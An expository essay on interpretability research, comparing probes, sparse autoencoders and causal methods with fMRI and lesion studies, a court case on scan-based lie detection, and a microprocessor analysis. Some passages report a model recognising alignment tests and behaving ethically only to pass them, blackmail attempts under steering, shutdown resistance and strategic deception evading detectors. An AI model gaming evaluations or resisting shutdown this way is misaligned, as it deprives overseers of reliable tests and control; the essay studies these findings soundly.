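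In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, so they could check the results. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. A real model's activations may have a different structure, so we can't infer from this figure how many features autoencoders miss in Gemma or Claude.

Smith and colleagues said the probing results alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget information, and successes in realistic settings were rare. The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but to keep them as a tool.

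### What the comparison tested

Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, thought the team had drawn too specific a lesson. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have helped, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. If they don't, that counts against using interpretability for the task, whatever method supplies the concepts. He doesn't count a plain probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to sort prompts and never examine the direction it has found.

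A DeepMind researcher replied that autoencoders should work on tasks people care about, and that he would have been happy if they had performed nearly as well as the plain probe. The size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concept. This could be because they are not good enough, or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

A commenter in the same discussion raised a problem that matters more for explaining answers. The researchers chose which prompts to label as harmful, and the model might represent harm slightly differently. An autoencoder that captured the model's representation could then do worse than a probe trained on the researchers' labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse.

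The experiment didn't do this. A prompt kept the label "harmful" even if its jailbreak got the model to comply. The score of 0.999 therefore shows that the activations contain information about which prompts are harmful, but not that this information affects whether the model refuses.

Plain probes also need labelled examples, which researchers don't always have. Marks gives the example of a model that might be telling users either what it believes or what it thinks they believe. If the two nearly always coincide in the available data, a probe can't learn to tell them apart, and Marks thinks that understanding the model's internals could be most valuable in such cases. He and his colleagues had used readable features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it identified people's occupations. He concedes that this demonstration was less impressive than it first seemed, because simply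 deleting gendered words also worked well.

### A programme built around measurable tasks

Later in 2025, DeepMind's team set out its conclusions in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It recommends that researchers start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a proxy task that can be measured in today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. It advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing complicated ones only if these fail. It says researchers who prefer to follow their curiosity should set a time limit in advance, then look for a task to test their findings on. The team aims for two weeks but says the right length varies.

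The team followed this advice when investigating shutdown resistance, relying on text alone because tools for looking inside Gemini 2.5 Pro took a lot of resources to apply. The researchers used to think that methods that use a model's internals were inherently more rigorous, but they no longer do.

The case they consider most instructive does use a model's internals. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda,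 2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods.

This was useful because it showed that the perfect score could not be trusted. But it's less clear what the 8% measures. Subtracting several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. The result therefore depends on which direction researchers subtract, and some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect of the intervention. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that ruling this out is a central difficulty.

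Researchers can also get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that only flags cases where a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception completely. Barez and colleagues list how well proxies represent the real goal among the field's open problems.

The programme also affects the research that causal-inference specialists favour, much of which uses GPT-2 small, a model on which researchers can run many careful interventions. DeepMind's team thinks such models are so different from current systems that findings may reflect quirks of the small model, and it wants projects that use them to make an especially convincing case for their relevance. It would also judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by their practical results, though it doesn't want them to stop.

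In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both could be right, since a field can support both kinds of project. The objection is strongest if nobody has yet thought of the ideas needed to explain models, because then we couldn't use any existing task to tell whether we were getting closer to them.

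The team still works on tools for examining models' internals, and has since released a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3, a later family of open models. It also reports that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models, which fits its preference for trying easy methods first.

### The argument from compression

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic about explaining networks through their neurons and circuits. Their argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

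1. An advanced model's distinctive capabilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. People can grasp and work with only a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a kilobyte could capture the model's behaviour, a much smaller model could probably do the same job.
4. Developers need large models because much of their complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers.
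5. An explanation short enough to grasp will therefore leave out many of these cases.
6. Dangerous behaviour often arises in such cases.

They conclude that researchers probably cannot produce a full explanation that a person could understand, and that a simplified one would miss much of what matters for safety.

A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, so the argument has some force even if the premises are only roughly right. The second premise seems too strict, though, because people understand aircraft with the help of manuals that nobody could remember in full. An explanation also doesn't have to contain everything in the weights. Someone could explain how a model recalls the capital of a state without listing all the capitals it knows.

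A larger problem is that the conclusion may not hold for single answers. The weights determine how a model responds to every possible prompt, but to explain one answer we only have to describe what made the difference on one prompt. That description could be short even if no short description covers the whole model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott give an example of this themselves. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it, because countless subconscious factors affected the choice. But sometimes there is an obvious reason, such as a tree that gives shade on a sunny day. The driver's brain is just as complex in both cases, so its complexity doesn't determine whether a particular choice has a short explanation.

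The same is true of models. If a model nearly always answers X with the expert sentence and hardly ever with a neutral one, "the expert sentence made the difference" is a short and accurate causal account. It explains why we got X instead of the right answer. It leaves out almost everything about how the model works, including how the sentence had its effect, and we can't predict from it what the model would do with a different question.

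Other answers may result from many small influences, with no main cause. Suppose a thousand influences each add 0.004 to the logit gap in favour of X, for a total of 4. Removing any fifty of them would lower the gap only to 3.8, and the model would still answer X. A correct explanation would have to list hundreds of influences or summarise them with some loss of detail. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether an answer has a short explanation, by testing whether a few changes account for most of the effect.

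Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's past failures. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. In another, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. These results are good reasons to distrust an explanation that merely looks convincing, but they don't show that no better explanation exists. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent", a harsher verdict than that of DeepMind's team, which sees real but partial progress.

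Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists study weather systems instead of single molecules. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the network's organisation matters more than any one component. In representation engineering, the approach they favour, researchers find patterns associated with properties such as honesty and then strengthen or suppress them.

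This disagreement is about which units to study, and it does not rule out causal explanation. The experiment that replaced Texas with California changed groups of features, and its result would have been just as informative if the researchers had found the representation of the state without identifying any single neuron.

### When a tool works for an unknown reason

Joshi and colleagues welcome the attention to practical results. However, they think success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

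The question marks in DeepMind's data show how this could happen. Before the researchers corrected the problem, a probe could have scored well by treating questions as harmless, and would then have missed a harmful request phrased as a question. They noticed the danger because they looked at what the feature responded to, so some understanding of why a tool worked helped them make a better one.

Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures in other work, such as edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They think autoencoder probes did poorly on unfamiliar data for the same reason, since the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new cases.

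But nobody had established why the plain probe worked either, and it scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A tool can evidently keep working when conditions change even if its users don't know why it works, but they have no way to tell when it will stop. The final test included only two new jailbreaks, and a good score on those is weak evidence about future ones.

DeepMind's team also tells researchers to test their tools on different data and look for ways the tools could fail. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state in advance what a tool's success depends on, for instance that harmful intent and style of wording varied separately in the training data. Researchers can then check that condition before using the tool elsewhere, although they can't be sure that future prompts will meet it.

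### Working detectors and reasons for answers

Usefulness is the right test for the hospital's purposes. The hospital can count how many of the repeated mistakes the warning catches and how many false alarms it gives, then check whether a second model that only reads the prompt does as well. If the warning does better, the hospital has good reason to use it on similar cases.

A correct warning from the probe would not explain why the model gave a particular diagnosis. The probe might work by detecting that the prompt mentions a senior doctor's opinion, and its warning could be correct even when the model would have made the same mistake without that opinion.

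An explanation can also be correct but of little use. An account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is less useful than a calculator to someone who only needs the sum.

Researchers can bring the two questions closer together by choosing tasks that depend on causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests looking for the smallest change to a prompt that predictably alters a behaviour, or predicting the result of an intervention before making it. In the hospital, one team might think the model follows the most senior doctor, and another that it follows whichever opinion comes last. Each team could predict the model's answer when a junior doctor's opinion comes after a senior doctor's. The team that predicts correctly has the more useful explanation and better evidence about why the model answers as it does.

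## The comparison with brain imaging, and what imaging can show

People often compare interpretability to a brain scan, which can lead them to expect that someone with the right instrument could look inside a model and see why it answered as it did. Neuroscientists have spent decades finding out how far brain scans can show why people answer as they do.

### Who makes the comparison

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company and the wider field had spent several years trying to build something like a very precise MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scan for AI models. In the long run, he wants a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems and scan again to see whether the treatment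 had worked, as a doctor might with a patient. Amodei would bet strongly on interpretability making such check-ups possible within 5 to 10 years, and he gave 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting most problems in a model. He also thought the practice was too undeveloped for a law to require it.

Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an explainer for businesses, compares the company's method for finding features with neuroscientists' use of MRI and EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. The company hopes such techniques will provide an audit trail for how a model produced a specific output. This is in one respect more ambitious than a check-up, which looks for general tendencies, because an audit trail has to explain a single answer.

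Kahn's Fortune article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’* (2025) described the method Anthropic used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers as a bit like functional MRI. Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, told Kahn that within a year or two we would know more about how these models think than about how people think. His reason was that researchers can do all the experiments they want on a model, which is an advantage over brain scanning.

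MRI machines have two quite different uses. An ordinary medical MRI shows anatomy. It can reveal a tumour, and doctors can check the scan against the tissue that a surgeon later removes. Functional MRI, or fMRI, tracks changes in the brain while a person does something, and researchers use it to draw conclusions about mental processes. Amodei's picture of scanning and treating a patient draws on the success of anatomical scans. But a tendency to lie isn't an anatomical structure, so looking for one is closer to what researchers attempt with fMRI, which has a weaker record. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites the criticism that fMRI has offered predictions instead of accounts of how the brain works, and has therefore had little clinical relevance.

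### What functional MRI measures

A functional MRI scanner measures neural activity indirectly, by detecting changes in the oxygen content of blood near the neurons. It records these changes in small blocks of brain called voxels, which are typically two or three millimetres across and hold hundreds of thousands of neurons. A neuron fires in about a millisecond, but the blood signal peaks roughly five seconds later.

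The standard account of the signal has four steps:

1. Neurons in a region become more active and use more oxygen.
2. Nearby blood vessels widen, and more blood flows in.
3. The extra blood brings more oxygen than the neurons use, so the proportion of haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen falls.
4. Haemoglobin without oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so when there is less of it the signal rises.

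Functional MRI measures the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Its absolute level means little, so researchers normally subtract the signal during a control task from the signal during the task they are studying. The coloured patches on a published brain image show where that difference passed a statistical threshold, though the rest of the brain was active too.

Even when the signal follows neural activity, it follows some kinds better than others. According to the review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, BOLD correlates better with local field potentials, which reflect the input a region receives and its local processing, than with the firing that carries messages to other regions. In some experiments, researchers suppressed the firing and the BOLD signal didn't change.

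The standard account also depends on blood flow increasing by more than oxygen use does. Suppose a region's oxygen use rises by 10%. If blood flow rises by 20%, the neurons extract a smaller share of the oxygen in the blood (1.10 / 1.20, a drop of about 8%), and the signal goes up. If blood flow rises by only 4%, the neurons extract a larger share (1.10 / 1.04, an increase of about 6%), and the signal can go down. A researcher who saw only the signal would conclude that the region had become more active in the first case and less active in the second.

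Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, checked how often this happens. They scanned 40 healthy people under several conditions, including mental arithmetic and a simple control task. Besides the BOLD signal, they measured blood flow and the share of oxygen extracted, and used these two measurements to calculate oxygen use in each voxel. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. Between arithmetic and the control task, this was true of 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. A replication with ten people and matched voxel sizes gave 40% for both groups of voxels.

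Some of these mismatches could be noise, since a small error can easily reverse the sign of the measured change in a voxel whose oxygen use hardly changed. Epp and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on voxels with significant changes in blood flow or oxygen use, leaving out those where large blood vessels might distort the result. The share of mismatched voxels dropped to between 11% and 29% where the signal rose, but was between 68% and 78% where it fell. So a rise in the signal is fairly good evidence that a region is using more oxygen, but a fall is poor evidence that it is using less.

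Oxygen use is only an indirect measure of neural activity, and Epp and colleagues estimated it from other MRI measurements. But *Task-evoked deactivations* measured glucose use instead and supports the same conclusion. Glucose use increased during a demanding task in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed the same or fell. A fall in the BOLD signal does sometimes accompany inhibitory activity, and *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* describes its origins as still unclear.

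### Reasoning backwards from activity

Even if a scanner showed exactly which brain regions were active, we would still have to work out what the person's mind was doing. In most experiments, researchers give people a task that involves a known mental process, such as reading, and record which regions become active. In reverse inference, they start from an active region and infer which process took place.

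The name comes from the psychologist Russell Poldrack, whose paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) described an "epidemic" of such reasoning. In one of his examples, the dorsal striatum became active when people punished others who had cheated them in an economic game. Because this region had been active in earlier studies of reward, the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the brain's reward system was more active in rats while they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

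The inference would be valid if the striatum were active only during reward. If it is active during other processes as well, its activity only makes reward more likely, by an amount that we can calculate with Bayes' rule:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

P(active) is the probability that the region is active, whether or not the process is taking place. Suppose the region is active in 80% of cases with the process and 40% of cases without it. Suppose also that, before seeing the scan, we gave the process a 50% chance of being involved. In 100 cases, the region would be active in 40 of the 50 with the process and 20 of the 50 without it. The process is present in 40 of the 60 cases with activity, so seeing activity in the scan raises its probability from 50% to about 67%.

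If the process had only a 20% chance of being present before the scan, the same result would raise that to 33%, and the process would still probably be absent. A region that is active less often can be better evidence if it is more selective. If a region is active in 40% of cases with the process but only 5% of cases without it, seeing it active would raise the probability from 50% to 89%.

Broca's area is well known for its role in language. Poldrack estimated how selective it is for language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. A block 20 millimetres wide in this area was active in 19% of the comparisons involving language (166 of 869) and 8% of the others (199 of 2,353). If the probability that language was involved starts at 50%, activity in the block raises it to 69%, an increase that counts as weak evidence by the usual convention.

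Smaller blocks gave stronger evidence of language. A block 4 millimetres wide multiplied the odds by 4.5, compared with 2.3 for the 20-millimetre block and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre block. The region researchers usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a block 28 millimetres wide, so many published inferences probably rest on fairly unselective evidence.

These figures depend on which studies were in the database, and on labels as broad as "language" or "memory". They also don't show whether a mental state caused a decision, which is the main thing someone looking for reasons wants to know. Even if a scan showed beyond doubt that a man was afraid when he turned down an investment, he might have turned it down because of the fees.

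### Decoding many regions at once

Poldrack suggested that networks of regions might be more selective than single regions. For example, if activity in each of three regions independently doubles the odds that a mental process is occurring, activity in all three multiplies the odds by eight, raising a probability of 50% to 89%. Regions often become active together, so the real gain is smaller.

Such calculations also need base rates, or how often each region is active across all kinds of task. Poldrack noted in a later article that base rates had been hard to obtain until researchers built large databases. The databases also let researchers train classifiers on whole-brain images instead of choosing a region in advance. Many early classifiers were very accurate at telling apart only a few tasks in a single laboratory, and *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical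 atlas of human cognition* found little evidence that they would generalize to new sites, experimental designs and groups of people.

Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, tested this by training neural networks on tens of thousands of brain images from a public repository, labelled with about 100 mental processes. They evaluated the networks on 6,500 images from a project kept out of the training data. The best-labelled version beat chance on 92% of the 51 testable processes. For a given image, the ten highest-ranked processes included 66% of the relevant ones, compared with about 9% for a random ranking.

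This is substantial evidence against the claim that brain activity reveals little about mental processes. But Menuet and colleagues also found that their networks sometimes relied on incidental features of the experiments. The networks detected face recognition mostly from brain activity connected with the right hand, because people in those experiments pressed a button when they recognised a face. The networks also confused perceiving emotion with perceiving faces, because most experiments on emotion use pictures of faces. With the original labels, they did no better than chance at detecting working memory.

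The button presses cause the same problem as the question marks in Google DeepMind's data on harmful prompts. To fix it, researchers would need experiments in which people recognise faces without pressing anything.

### Four failures of method

While these arguments about interpretation went on, other researchers were finding that many of the reported activations might not be there at all.

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the task in 16 of 8,064 voxels. The analysis had tested each voxel separately, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, so about eight false alarms would be expected by chance. Noise is similar in neighbouring voxels, so false alarms tend to come in groups. When the researchers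 corrected for the number of tests, the activity disappeared. Neuroscientists already knew about these corrections, but many published studies had not applied them.

**Circular correlations.** Also in 2009, Edward Vul and colleagues investigated surprisingly strong correlations between brain activity and traits such as personality. For 55 articles, they asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations. More than half had picked the voxels that correlated most strongly with the trait, then reported the average correlation in those same voxels. To see the problem, suppose a study has 20 people and 10,000 voxels, none related to the trait. About 25 voxels will correlate with it above 0.6 by chance. If the researchers select those voxels and report their average correlation, it has to be above 0.6. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels with one half of the data and measuring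 the correlation in the other half.

Correcting for multiple tests controls false positives only if the correction's assumptions hold. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues took brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. They ran about three million such analyses with the most common software packages. Because there was no task, any significant result was a false positive, and these should have appeared in 5% of the analyses. With some common settings the rate reached 70%. The errors came mainly from methods that look for clusters of active voxels, which relied on false assumptions about how noise spreads across the brain. Methods that test single voxels produced far fewer false positives.

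In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on whether a hypothesis had a significant effect. But when the researchers combined the teams' brain maps, they found substantial agreement on which regions were active. Much of the disagreement arose when teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers.

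Some of these failures are more serious than others. Méloux and colleagues attribute the salmon result to a simple oversight that researchers can correct. The disagreement between teams is harder to remove, because many of their choices were reasonable. A reader who sees only one analysis can't tell whether another would have given the opposite answer. None of the remedies makes reverse inference safer, since a region can be truly active and still not indicate the process the researcher has in mind. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability also produces false findings like the salmon result.

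### What lesions and stimulation add

Brain imaging shows that activity in a region occurs together with a mental process. To find out whether the region contributes to that process, researchers need cases in which something has changed the region.

The earliest evidence came from injuries and strokes. In 1861, the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had been able to say little more than the syllable "tan" and found damage in what is now called Broca's area. If people with damage there have trouble speaking, the area probably does something necessary for speech. The evidence is stronger if damage to this area impairs speech but not face recognition, and damage to another area does the reverse, because general ill health alone can't explain that pattern.

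Natural damage is a poor experiment, though. The damage from a stroke follows the blood vessels rather than the boundaries researchers are interested in, and it can cut fibres that only pass through an area. The brain also reorganises afterwards, so a patient may recover an ability that had depended on the damaged area.

Researchers can choose where and when to stimulate the brain. They can send magnetic pulses through the skull or, in patients who need brain surgery, apply a current directly to the brain. The effect is usually temporary, so they can compare the same person with and without it. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives an example from language. Suppose scans link four regions to the sounds of words, their identity, grammar and meaning. If stimulating each region disrupts only its own function, apart from changing what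 it passes on to the others, the regions are causes of those functions and not just correlated with them. Varying the timing of the stimulation shows the order in which the regions act.

Van Bree would not yet call this an explanation of how the brain handles language. It shows where and when the processing happens, but not how the neurons in a region interact to do it. He compares predictions that don't use the mechanism to reading a speedometer, which indicates a car's speed very accurately but doesn't make the car move. By his test, we understand a system if we know its parts well enough to change them so that it produces one particular output instead of another. Anthropic's researchers met a similar standard when they replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento".

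Some purposes don't require this much. A surgeon who needs to avoid damaging a patient's speech can act on knowing that a region matters for speech, without knowing how its circuits work. Stimulation has a different limitation for explaining a particular past decision. It can show that a region affects a person's choices in an experiment, but it can't test the choice they made last year, because they made it without stimulation and can't make it again.

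### Scan-based lie detection in court

In the case of Lorne Semrau, an American court had to decide what a brain scan could show about a past decision. Semrau was a psychologist who ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing for visits under a code that paid more than the correct one. He said he had acted in good faith, so the case depended partly on his state of mind several years earlier.

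His lawyer approached Steven Laken, head of Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection. Laken had built his method on laboratory studies in which people typically pretended to steal something, such as a ring, and then lied about it in the scanner. In December 2009 he scanned Semrau twice while asking him questions such as whether he had used the code to cheat Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The first scan, about the billing code, indicated that Semrau was not being deceptive. The second, about separate charges for another kind of test, indicated that he was. Laken blamed tiredness, repeated the second scan two weeks later with shorter questions, and got "not deceptive".

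The trial court refused to let the jury hear about the scans, and the jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud. When he appealed, Judge Jane Stranch (2012) wrote for a unanimous court of appeals in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* that the trial court had been entitled to exclude the evidence. The decision rested on two separate rules, according to Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012).

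Rule 702 requires expert testimony to come from reliable methods, reliably applied. Laken cited accuracy of 86% to 97%, though one of his later studies found 71%. Nobody knew the error rate in real cases, where the person might go to prison and the events might be years old. It would also be hard to measure, because there is often no independent way to know who is lying. Semrau was 63, while the people in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50. None of those studies had repeated a scan because of an unwelcome result, and the court worried that the reasoning for doing so could justify testing anyone repeatedly until they passed.

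Laken misread such a figure when he defended the third scan. In one study, only 6% of truthful people had passed the test. His report took this to mean that a "deceptive" result was right only 6% of the time for someone who claimed to be telling the truth. A statistician, Peter Imrey, testified that this was incorrect. If 100 liars and 100 truthful people took the test and every liar failed, 94 truthful people would fail too, so about 52% of those who failed would be lying. Failing is therefore almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't suggest that someone is honest.

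Laken also described a "not deceptive" result as 100% accurate. In the same example, that is true only because no liars pass. If 6 of the 100 liars also passed, liars and truthful people would be equally likely to pass, so a pass would be worthless too. The value of Semrau's third scan therefore depended on how often liars pass when they have a lot to lose, which nobody had measured.

Rule 403 lets a court exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so it could not suggest questions or watch. Semrau risked nothing, since nobody would have heard about a failure. The court was also wary of using a lie detector just to make a witness more believable. Laken conceded that his method assessed all the answers together. It could not show which were true, so Semrau could have lied about some of the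 most important ones and still passed.

The appeal court considered only whether the trial judge's decision was reasonable, so its ruling doesn't establish that fMRI lie detection can't work. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a Maryland judge had also excluded similar evidence from a murder trial a month earlier because scientists did not generally accept the method. The appeal court allowed that a better technology might one day be admissible, in a passage quoted in Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*.

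Greater accuracy alone would not meet all of its objections. Laken acknowledged that a scan shows at most whether someone believes what they are saying during the test. A perfect lie detector could have shown that in 2009 Semrau believed he had billed in good faith. But the jury needed to know what he had intended when he sent the bills, and people can be sincerely wrong about their own reasons.

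## Where a language model differs from a scanned brain

A developer who has saved the prompt, the settings and the random seed can run a language model again under nearly the same conditions, and can record or change any number it computes along the way. Nobody could return Lorne Semrau to the moment when he chose a billing code and watch him choose again.

### Limits of imaging that do not carry over

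In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed reasons why interpretability research is easier than neuroscience. Most of his examples were networks that recognise images, but nearly all of the reasons apply to language models too.

| | Person in an fMRI scanner | Language model whose weights are available |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Blood oxygen in blocks of hundreds of thousands of neurons | The exact value of every activation |
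| Timing | A signal that peaks about five seconds late | Every step of the computation, in order |
| Wiring | Largely unknown, including how strongly neurons affect one another | Every weight |
| Repeating a trial | The person remembers, tires and moves | The same run, as often as needed |
| Changing a part | Stimulation of a region, or damage that nobody chose | Any activation or weight, restored afterwards |
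| Copies | No two brains are the same | Identical copies, and new versions trained on other data |
| Permission | Approval by an ethics board | None needed for an ablation |

Measuring a language model's activations avoids the errors that come from inferring one quantity from another. In fMRI, when the BOLD signal falls, the neurons may be using less oxygen or more. A researcher can read an activation directly, because it is the number that the next step of the computation uses.

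The effects of a lesion are also easier to isolate in a model than in a brain. A patient's brain may reorganise in the months after a stroke. A model can't relearn during an ablation because its weights stay fixed, although other components may compensate within the same run. Restoring the original value returns the model to exactly its previous state.

Olah also points out that many scientists can study the same network. He and his collaborators all knew unit 447 in one layer of an image network as a car detector and could build on one another's findings. A neuroscientist who discovers an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and colleagues elsewhere can't examine it.

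One technique on his list, adjusting an input until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, is less useful for language. With images, researchers can start with random noise and change it step by step. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity, which helps to show whether the neuron responds to a whole dog's head or only to an ear. Text is harder to adjust this way because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

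Olah is glad not to need ethics boards, but he thinks it's worth asking whether artificial networks might someday deserve moral consideration.

All this requires the model's weights, which only the developer has for most leading models. The weights let a researcher record every activation and run experiments, but the activations come without labels for what they represent. Reverse inference, which means inferring a process from the activity seen with it, is therefore as risky with a model as with a brain. A direction that is active when a model lies in an experiment may also be active when it writes fiction.

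### A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data would be enough to understand a system. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate the chip running video games. The simulation supplied the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, without noise. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as if they were an animal's behaviours.

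The chip is a good test because engineers already know how it works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers, which store one byte each. Then it fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards that description.

| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
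|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | Transistors carry out basic operations and are not specific to any game |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the screen | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
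| Averaging activity over regions, as fMRI does | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | In Pitfall, the accumulator, a store for results, doesn't affect the registers | It does affect them |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Correct, but of little help in explaining how the chip processes information |

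The lesion experiment is the one most like ablating a model's components. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only some of the games. Transistors implement simple operations such as addition, so these differences mostly reflect which operations each game happens to use. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs isn't specialized for Donkey Kong, and we couldn't rely on the results to predict what a fourth game would need. Similarly, an attention head whose removal stops a model from following experts might only implement a simpler operation that following experts happens to use.

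Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons why their analyses revealed so little. Each game uses many of the chip's operations together, and the researchers simulated only the start of each game. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single sum. The method that found six patterns could detect only linear relationships. It also did not account for the chip's hierarchy, in which transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders form part of the unit that does arithmetic.

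More fundamentally, none of these methods suggests what kind of part to look for. Someone who understood binary numbers could search for an adder and check whether they had found one, but anyone else would see only a group of transistors switching on and off. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that the missing element was a theory of how structure gives rise to function.

### Whether the chip is a fair comparison

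A reader's comment on Slashdot quotes the machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux as saying that the 6502 microprocessor is about as different from a brain as it could be. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they add that many of the differences ought to make the chip easier to analyse. It has a few thousand parts, all of one type, and involves no randomness.

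*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* offers a better reply. Engineers design computers in separate layers, so that someone can program a game without thinking about transistors and later run it on a different machine. We therefore have little reason to expect a single transistor's activity to correspond to anything in the game. Nervous systems have no such separation, because development and learning adjust the whole system gradually and can't redesign one part from scratch while leaving the rest untouched. Training a neural network similarly adjusts weights throughout the network in whatever direction improves the overall result. The essay argues that this ties internal activity more closely to the things the system deals with. Amodei makes a related point when he repeats Olah's remark that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built.

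The results of the two fields fit this argument. Neuroscientists have found neurons in human brains that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and Anthropic's researchers got a language model to answer "Sacramento" by replacing a representation of Texas with one of California. The essay offers its explanation only as a guess, however. People designed the chip to have a short textbook account, but nobody designed a language model's internal organisation, so there may be no equally clear account of it to find. The essay concludes that neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the world and can sometimes steer behaviour with them, but surely can't yet explain a brain or a language model as clearly as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

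Interpretability researchers also have methods that Jonas and Kording didn't try, such as interchange interventions. On the 6502, a researcher could copy a register's contents from one run into another and check whether the sum changes as predicted. That would probably work where removing transistors failed, but the researcher would have to think of registers first.

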